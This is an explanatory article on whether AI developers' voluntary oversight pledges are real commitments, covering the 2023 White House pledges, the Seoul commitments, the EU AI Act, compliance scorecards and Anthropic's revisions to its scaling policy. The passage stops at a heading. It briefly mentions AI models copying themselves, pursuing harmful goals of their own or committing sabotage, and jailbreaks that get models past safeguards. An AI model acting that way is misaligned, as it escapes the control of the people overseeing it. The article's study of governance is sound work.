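# Voluntary sign-on to AI oversight schemes: are developers' endorsements of self-regulation real commitments?

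## What it means to sign on to an oversight scheme

Since 2023 the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems have praised, joined or proposed schemes for overseeing their own work. Some schemes came from governments and some from the industry, and most are not laws. News reports often say a company has "signed on" to one, which can mean anything from a friendly remark by the chief executive to a detailed promise. The difference matters to legislators deciding whether they still need to pass a law, and to anyone who wonders whether a company will keep its word once that becomes expensive.

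Three episodes from 2026 show how much oversight schemes differ in how firmly they bind developers. In July Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new body that would test the most capable AI models before release. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, responded on social media that "this is a thoughtful proposal from Demis", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*. In September leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to internal safety controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump called it morally binding. On 2 August the European Commission's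 AI Office began enforcing the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose AI models. A company that ignores its duties under the Act risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Altman's post committed him to nothing, and he could have opposed the new body the next day without breaking his word. The signatories of the accord did make a promise, but no regulator gained the power to enforce it. Companies covered by the AI Act have legal duties whether or not they promised anything.

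Altman's post was an endorsement, a public statement of support for a scheme that creates no duty for the speaker. The accord contains voluntary commitments, which are public promises by a company to do something that no law requires. The AI Act imposes binding obligations, which are duties that someone other than the company can enforce, with a consequence for breach. These terms describe individual acts, and OpenAI appears in all three episodes, so there is no single answer to whether it has committed itself to oversight.

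The line between voluntary and binding commitments can be unclear. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it and Meta did not. Meta's duties under the Act are the same either way. Binding obligations can also come from laws that are not specific to AI. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it relied on a general ban on "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

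In practice, regulators often enforce binding obligations through formal letters, which a company does not receive for merely praising a proposal. On 29 August 2026, less than a month after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model makers. More than 30 of the recipients had not published the required summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explained that such a request must set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

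### Some vocabulary

Self-regulation means that an industry itself writes, checks or enforces the rules that govern it. Its most developed form is the self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds to set and enforce its rules, usually under a government agency. Hassabis took as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Each scheme defines the term differently, and the definition decides which models a promise covers. The White House pledges of July 2023 applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. Under that wording, the pledges would not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. When eight more companies joined in September 2023,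 the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets out both versions. California's 2025 law instead uses a threshold of more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Hassabis would use scores on benchmark tests that the new body would choose and keep updating.

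A safety framework is a document a company publishes to say which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with building a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. Several companies wrote theirs before any law required one. California now requires one from developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million.

An external evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a company's models or examines its safeguards. AI companies do much of their own testing, so a model's developer is often also its main examiner, a concern that Business Standard's *US AI accord* described. Verification has a narrower meaning. It is a check by someone other than the company that the company did what it promised. An evaluator can test a model thoroughly for dangerous capabilities without knowing whether the company kept its other promises, such as those about security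 or staffing.

### Why a promise can mean something without a law

Economists who study communication between people with different interests think the parts of an endorsement not backed by a fine can still be more than public relations.

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) use the term for messages that are costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable but may still change what the listener believes. They argue that such talk can be informative when the speaker has no reason to lie. In their example, an employer has a demanding job that suits an able worker and an easy job that suits a less able one. The applicant, Sally, knows her ability, but the employer does not. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she will tell the truth, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily monitor performance in it, Sally will want that job and claim to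 be able whatever her ability, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

A developer's announcement that it is devoted to safety is fairly weak evidence that it is careful, because careful and careless developers alike gain when customers, staff and legislators believe it. Praise for someone else's proposal has the same weakness, especially when it is vague. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reported that Musk, who runs xAI, called the Hassabis plan "a thoughtful framework overall" and a good starting point for discussions. That praise is compatible with later opposing every clause of the plan.

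A speaker may also make a sincere promise about future conduct and later find it advantageous to break it. Farrell and Rabin analyzed two simple games relevant to this problem. In the first, two partners in a joint enterprise each choose high or low effort. In the second, two hunters each choose to hunt either a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or rabbits, which either can catch alone. The table gives one player's payoff, with "cooperates" standing for high effort or for hunting the stag.

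| | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects while the other cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint enterprise | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 9 | 0 | 8 | 7 |

In the joint enterprise, a partner always does better by slacking, getting 8 instead of 7 if the other works hard and 6 instead of 5 if the other slacks, so a promise of high effort is empty. In the stag hunt, a hunter who trusts the other to go for the stag does better by going too, getting 9 instead of 8. An announcement can help there, because if the other hunter believes it and goes for the stag, the speaker has a reason to carry it out.

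Much of the theoretical case for voluntary pledges depends on AI developers' incentives. If each gains by cutting short its safety tests whatever its rivals do, a joint pledge changes nothing. If each would prefer to test properly as long as the others do, a joint pledge might be enough. Even then, the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out, players who don't intend to cooperate have a reason to promise that they will. In a stag hunt, a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits still does better if the other chases the stag (8 against 7), so he would also promise to chase it. Farrell and Rabin accepted the force of this argument but suspected that talk would do a good deal of good anyway. They also cited experiments in which people playing similar games for moderate stakes behaved as if they wanted to cooperate whenever the other player did. The stakes between AI companies are higher, so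 that result may not carry over.

A statement can also carry information because it costs something to make. The economist Michael Spence shared the 2001 Nobel prize for work on this, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) summarised as showing when people who know more can take costly actions that credibly inform people who know less. Stanford News' *Stanford's Spence wins Nobel for economics* gave the example of a car dealer who offers a warranty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warranty lets a dealer charge $1,000 more, and that repairs under it will cost $200 for a sound car and $3,000 for a bad one. A dealer with a sound car gains $800 by offering the warranty, while a dealer with a bad car loses $2,000. Only the first will offer it, so the buyer can infer that a car with a warranty is sound. Saying "it's a great car" costs neither dealer anything, so both will say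 it.

According to Kirmani and Rao's *No Pain, No Gain* (2000), a signal separates good firms from bad ones when sending it is more profitable than keeping quiet for good firms and less profitable for bad ones. If both kinds of firm profit from sending it, both send it, and buyers cannot tell them apart. They also distinguish signals that cost money up front, such as heavy advertising, from those that cost money only if the claim proves false, such as a warranty. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) draws a similar distinction for governments in a crisis. Leaders can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, or tie their hands by taking a public position that voters will punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders did better on average by tying their hands.

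CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in 2023 and counted public commitments to test AI models among the ways of tying hands. It listed three other kinds of costly signal:

- sunk costs, such as large investments in testing facilities
- installment costs, which the sender goes on paying in the future, such as continuing verification of AI systems
- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but can recover over time, such as investment in models whose workings people can inspect

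On this account, a voluntary commitment can be serious without any law behind it, as long as backing down would hurt the developer. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of promises between rival states, defines a commitment as a pledge about future action, and a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the pledger will uphold.

Theory cannot settle whether backing down would hurt an AI company. Fearon's leaders have voters watching them, but customers and journalists cannot punish a breach they never hear about. Wang and colleagues pointed out that voluntary measures carry no penalties and often come with no monitoring, so a company can sign, change nothing and still look responsible. Even where the signal is weak, voluntary measures have advantages. Wang and colleagues noted that they let companies try different ways of meeting the same goal, aim at something other than minimising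 legal risk, and follow one set of practices across countries with very different laws.

### Six questions to ask of any scheme

What a signature is worth depends on details that headlines usually leave out. Six questions bring most of them to light.

1. **Who wrote the rule?** A company that drafts its own promise can omit whatever would be awkward. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes this complaint about the pledges of 2023 and 2024: AI companies designed the commitments, defined the risks and chose the criteria for judging them.

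2. **Is the duty specific, and does it have a date?** Companies promised the White House in 2023 to commit "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to name a day on which a company would have failed to do that. Under California's law, by contrast, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

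3. **Who checks?** The answer may be the company, an evaluator that the company picked, or a regulator. Signatories of the White House accord agreed to use an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord has no common auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could pass quite different examinations. A law can be weak here too. State Senator Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill in California contained a section on third-party audits, and the one that became law does not, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported.

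4. **What does the public get to see?** A company may keep a promise and publish no evidence of it, sometimes for a good reason, since a detailed account of how it protects its models could help a thief. Wang and colleagues suggested that signatories publish a report six months after signing to say what they did about each commitment.

5. **What follows a breach?** It may be nothing, bad press, expulsion from a club, a fine or a lawsuit. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is a small sum for a company with revenue in the billions.

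6. **How easily can the company leave, or rewrite the rule?** *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts the companies' ability to correct their own commitments as a real strength, and their freedom to revise them alone as a failing. Both judgements seem right. Companies do need to update a safety rule when the technology changes, but if they need nobody's consent they can also drop the rule in the week when it starts to bite.

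The third question probably matters most, because a precise duty with a heavy penalty does little if nobody outside the company can tell whether it has complied.

### The AI schemes by date

- July 2023: seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House; eight more follow in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.
- May 2024: companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul.
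- July 2025: the European Commission publishes its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI; its power to fine model makers under the AI Act begins on 2 August 2026.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2026.
- 14 July 2026: Hassabis proposes an industry-funded standards body, and competitors at Microsoft and OpenAI encourage the idea, as Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026) reported.
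- 29 September 2026: six companies and President Trump sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

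## The White House commitments of 2023 and how well they were kept

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to a list of voluntary commitments on AI. He called them "real" and "concrete", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and said that managing the risks would still take new laws, regulations and oversight. Eight more companies signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Officials described the pledges as a "bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024).

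These were the first major promises that leading AI companies made to a government, so they have the longest record to examine.

### Eight promises and their limits

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out what the first seven companies agreed to do:

1. Test models by red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find its flaws. The tests should cover weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-copying and bias.
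2. Share information about dangers, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need in order to run a copy.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Give people a way to tell whether audio or images came from an AI system, for example through watermarks.
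6. Publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests.
7. Do research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Five of the eight commitments (the first, third, fourth, fifth and sixth) covered only models "within scope". For the first seven signatories, that meant models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which could be read in two ways. If "current" meant July 2023, nearly every flagship model since then would count. If it meant the day of release, a company whose new model was slightly weaker than a rival's would not have to red-team it or report on it, however dangerous it was. The September text removed the ambiguity by comparing each model to the signatory's own best model, but it left out any cheaper and slightly weaker model, even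 one that millions of people use.

Other qualifications are easy to miss. The watermarking promise applied to systems introduced "after the watermarking system is developed", and the companies set no date for developing one. They agreed to publish tests for dangerous capabilities only as far as they judged publication responsible. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), also required information sharing to be consistent with "contractual obligations", so a company could cite a confidentiality clause as a reason not to share.

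The companies also said they "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The document does not specify whose regulations these would be, name anyone to check on the companies, or set a deadline for any of the eight promises.

### Scoring sixteen companies

The document contained no test for whether a company had done enough, so Wang and colleagues built one. They split the text into 30 excerpts and turned each into a yes-or-no question, called an indicator. The seventh commitment, for instance, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

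For each company, Wang and colleagues gathered what it had published by 31 December 2024, including blog posts, technical reports and usage policies. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis because they thought it fairer to let companies control their own scores by deciding what to disclose. Two of the four authors independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and all four authors settled the rest together. Two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time, so the scores involved a fair amount of judgement. The team blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments and published a reason for every score.

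OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%. Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%) followed, then Amazon and Meta, both at 66.7%. IBM was seventh with 53.3%. Apple came last with four points, or 13.3%. The average score was 53.3%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
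| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outside reports | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% (23% on another count) |

The watermarking score overstates the companies' compliance because half of them had no flagship model that produced sound or images, and Wang and colleagues gave those companies all four points by default. Every company also earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards, because all sixteen belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a federal agency had set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

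The two figures for weight security differ because of how Palantir was scored. Wang and colleagues' headline finding is an average of 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, including Palantir. Their detailed score sheet instead gives Palantir full marks by default, because they did not consider it a developer of frontier models, which raises the average to 22.9% and leaves ten companies at zero. Weight security has the lowest average of the commitments in both cases.

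### How one point is won or lost

The third commitment included limiting access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". To earn a point for this, a company had to show publicly that it restricted access to the weights themselves, not just to data or computer code.

OpenAI got the point for describing an internal service that manages access to sensitive resources, including model weights. Cohere had written that only authorised employees who needed it for their role could reach its cloud infrastructure "and other sensitive tools", but Wang and colleagues gave it zero because access to cloud infrastructure is not the same as access to weights. Anthropic also got zero, because its policy discussed tools for managing access without specifically mentioning weights. Google got the point for limiting access to personnel who needed it for business purposes. The reason Wang and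 colleagues gave for Google's point doesn't mention weights either, so it is hard to see why Google passed and Cohere failed.

These four scores measure what each company had written down, and in how much detail, so they don't show that Anthropic guarded its weights less well than Google did. One sentence in a policy document would have earned Anthropic a twenty-fifth point and a tie with OpenAI for first place.

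### What the scores can show

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a zero can mean a company kept its promise without publishing evidence, since companies had promised to publish evidence only under the sixth commitment, on public reporting. They accepted that a company might have good reason to stay silent about its security. But at least one company had publicly met each weight-security indicator, so they argued that the others could probably disclose more without harming themselves. That seems right for a general statement that an access policy exists, but less so for details a thief could use.

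A high score does not establish what a company did, either. OpenAI has full marks for red-teaming. Two of the three points rest on its published account of testing one model, o1, and the third on a network of outside experts it had set up to help assess risks. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* repeated a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of another model, GPT-4o, in a single week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The promise covered all major releases within scope, but the scoring method looks at one flagship model per company and excludes journalism, so it could not have picked this up.

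The scoring also gave some companies fewer points than the text of the pledge arguably entitled them to. Under the fourth commitment, a company could either set up a bounty for people who find weaknesses or add its AI systems to an existing bounty programme. Wang and colleagues treated these as two separate indicators, so Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta, which each did one of the two, scored 50%. If either had been enough, those five would have had full marks and the average for the commitment would have risen from 34% to 50%.

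In other places the scoring was generous. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against the same goal. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues also doubted whether such vague promises meant much.

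Companies that signed earlier scored higher. The first seven averaged 69.0% and the next eight 44.6%. Apple, which signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13.3%. Wang and colleagues thought extra time was not the main reason for the gap between the first two groups, since both had more than 15 months to keep their promises. They suspected that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. The six top scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of the most advanced models.

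None of this shows that signing changed what a company did. Wang and colleagues searched for evidence from the beginning of 2023 onward, which includes more than six months before anyone signed. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children by taking part in a task force, for which they cited a 2019 source, four years older than its signature. To measure the effect of the pledges, they would have needed to know what the companies were doing before signing, or what the companies would have done without the pledges. This is part of the reason they recommended regular public reports.

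### What the companies said in reply

Several signatories have published accounts of how they kept the commitments, some of which Wang and colleagues disputed. Meta counted its public releases about its models' capabilities and limitations as information sharing, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing information that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited a bug bounty for AI-powered cyber threats but got no point because it had not specified that the bounty covered its own AI systems. Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that lists its actions on each commitment, but noted that the page doesn't prove those actions were enough.

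Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that Meta and Microsoft did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger named in the first commitment. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company ran no specific test for this but said that it did test for autonomous hacking, which could be considered a precursor. That is a reasonable defence of Meta's priorities, but it is also an admission that the company was not doing what the commitment describes.

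Stein-Perlman concluded that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, often weakly. The bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta satisfied the wording of the commitment but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He also said that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, whereas Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both bounty points for including them.

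In July 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories how well they had kept their commitments, and all but Inflection answered. The Benton Institute's digest of the results, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, noted more red-teaming and watermarking but found it unclear what the commitments themselves had changed.

Several people also defended the pledges, telling Transformer that they were a good first step, quicker and more flexible than legislation, and that they let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in use. A promise can be useful in this way even when companies keep it unevenly, because officials learn which duties make sense and which are too vague to write into law. Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at Amazon, said that the pledges had served as a foundation for the company's work with governments around the world.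 Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued that voluntary testing could not be enough indefinitely and that outside assessments would eventually need "teeth".

### After the change of administration

In January 2025 President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which had imposed mandatory requirements on some developers. Nobody cancelled the companies' pledges, which are still on the archived Biden White House website.

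Whether the companies are still bound, even by their own account, depends on the clause about regulations. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act cover some of the same ground, and a company that wanted to drop its pledges could argue that these laws have replaced them. A critic could answer that the White House was collecting promises ahead of American federal rules, and that neither law requires anyone to work on cancer or climate change. The White House never appointed anyone to settle such an argument or check on the companies. Emails released by the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, show that it asked Amazon for a statement while preparing a report on the signatories' progress.

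### The AI Safety Index

The most recent broad assessment of AI companies' safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. It used public documents and surveyed the companies, so unlike Wang and colleagues, it could consider unpublished information. Seven experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

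The table sets the results beside those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Signed the 2023 pledges | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (as Google) | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | No | D | F |
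| DeepSeek | No | D | F |
| Mistral | No | Not graded | F |

The four signatories hold the top four places. As with the early signers in Wang and colleagues' study, this may only mean that companies with stronger safety programmes were more willing to sign. The worst results were for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity. No company scored above a D+ in that category on the Future of Life Institute's scorecard.

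The index grades safety practice against the panel's own standards, so a company could keep every promise it has made and still fail. Each expert decided how to weigh each piece of evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot retrace how a company got a C+. By contrast, anyone can look up the reason for each of Wang and colleagues' 480 scores and dispute it. The number of indicators for current harms also rose from seven to nine between the two editions, so a small change in a company's grade may reflect the change in indicators rather than a change in its practice.

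The publisher also has a stake in the argument. In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI safety rules, according to a notice on its page *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, and low grades help that cause. One of the seven graders, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Most of the other graders are university researchers, though, and evidence from campaigners can still be accurate.

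One finding in the index depends less on the graders' standards. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached certain danger thresholds, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The White House commitments did not include pausing. The companies had made those pledges in their own safety frameworks, which they publish and revise themselves, so readers can check the finding by comparing the old versions with the new ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative in place.

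## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and companies' freedom to rewrite their own rules

Most of the companies that have a safety framework wrote it after promising to do so in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit that South Korea and the UK hosted there, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more have joined since, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* names Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and Zhipu of China among the first sixteen. None of these four had signed the earlier commitments at the White House.

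### What the signatories promised

Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025 and to set thresholds beyond which it would treat a severe risk as "intolerable" unless it had adequate safeguards. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its threshold. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, called this a strong pre-commitment because it puts preventing an emergency ahead of the commercial pressure to release.

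The weak point is that each company sets its own threshold, runs its own tests and judges its own safeguards, so a company that sets its threshold high enough will never have to stop. The signatories also wrote that their approaches "may evolve", provided that they publicly explain the changes and the reasons for them (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). This clause covers how companies meet the commitments, so it may not allow them to drop one.

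### Twelve out of twenty

In March 2025, a few weeks after the Paris deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed seven signatories that had published no safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks. The other eleven of the twenty signatories had published frameworks, though xAI's was still a draft.

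Nvidia published its framework later in 2025. The other eight had still not published when METR updated its list in December. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) likewise covers twelve published frameworks. In early 2026, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, also counted twelve, Anthropic and eleven others. So a year after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories had still not published a framework, the only commitment with a date attached. If IBM and Samsung are generously counted as having published, the number falls to six.

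None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu) had published a safety framework, but Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the failure was not specific to China. Mistral, Inflection and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had not published one either. The Seoul text set no penalty for missing the deadline, and METR's list of names is about the closest thing to one.

Still, there is better evidence of an effect for the Seoul commitments than for the White House pledges, because it is easy to check whether a company has a framework. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had one before the summit. The other nine frameworks appeared afterwards, eight of them by March 2025. Some of those companies might have written one anyway, but a fixed deadline and a public list of companies without one probably helped.

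The promise to stop is harder to keep than the promise to publish a framework, and whether it still holds depends on what changes each company has since made to its framework.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments, and later said the policy helped satisfy them. By July 2026 it had issued nine versions, all of them public, so anyone can compare them.

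The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. The levels were loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

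Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and at least every three months. It aimed for the tests to give a warning with a sixfold margin before the danger point. If a warning came before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training while it worked out how dangerous the model was. It would not resume training a model close to the next level until those safeguards were ready. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

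The table follows that promise, and the exceptions to it, through the later versions.

| Version | Promise about stopping | When Anthropic could go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | To "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever safeguards fall behind | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | "Not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | If a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
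| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | To delay its most capable models if it is clearly ahead, or if it falls short of rivals who all have strong safeguards | In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one |

Williams and Freund traced the exception in the middle row to a footnote in version 2, where it replaced the much narrower one about emergencies. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the footnote allows the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival is acting recklessly, because its own contribution to the danger "would be small". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

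### The smaller changes of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy alongside version 2.0, and the review is still in Anthropic's log of policy updates (2026). In it, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do, and that the tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold margin.

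Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is easy to believe of a three-day delay. It also deserves credit for disclosing them, since outsiders were unlikely to find out otherwise. But it responded partly by loosening the rules it had failed to meet. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter one had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality, and it dropped the sixfold margin, because the science was not good enough to calculate one. Both reasons are sensible, but a company that wanted only to avoid further embarrassment would have made the same changes.

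In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy removed another promise, made in 2023, to define tests for ASL-4 before first training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic called that approach needlessly complex and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It kept part of the promise's purpose by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, but it left the safeguards for that threshold to a future update.

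Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched with ASL-3 safeguards. The new version changed one footnote, on theft by insiders. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. It now excluded every insider who had access, or could request access, to the systems that process model weights.

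Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees were in a position to steal the weights. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it at any time in the previous seven months and did so the week before the standard came into force. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, later gave a more practical reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that some people had believed the company was aiming to stop even sophisticated technical staff from stealing the weights, which would have been unrealistic in the time available.

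### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 replaced the promise in the middle row of the table. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it puts the most demanding safeguards in the second group. "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally," the company wrote in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

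The remaining pause commitment applies only to "highly capable" models. To meet that very high bar, either Anthropic's models must be able to replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI must have dramatically accelerated AI progress itself. Even for such a model, Anthropic promises to delay because of a clear lead only while it believes it has one. Anthropic itself judges who is ahead, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to know.

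The rewrite also removed an older threshold, for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case", an argument with evidence that it had made the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own acceptably low. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 took effect fourteen days later, without the threshold. Williams and Freund noted that the rewrite also removed the duty to produce an affirmative case, though some of the same analysis may appear in a new series of risk reports. Before the rewrite, Anthropic had also chosen to publish a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it was not avoiding the subject.

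In exchange, the company took on new disclosure duties. It will publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskier of the models it uses only internally. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress on them. If its main justification for going ahead is that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, must both approve.

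### Anthropic's reasons

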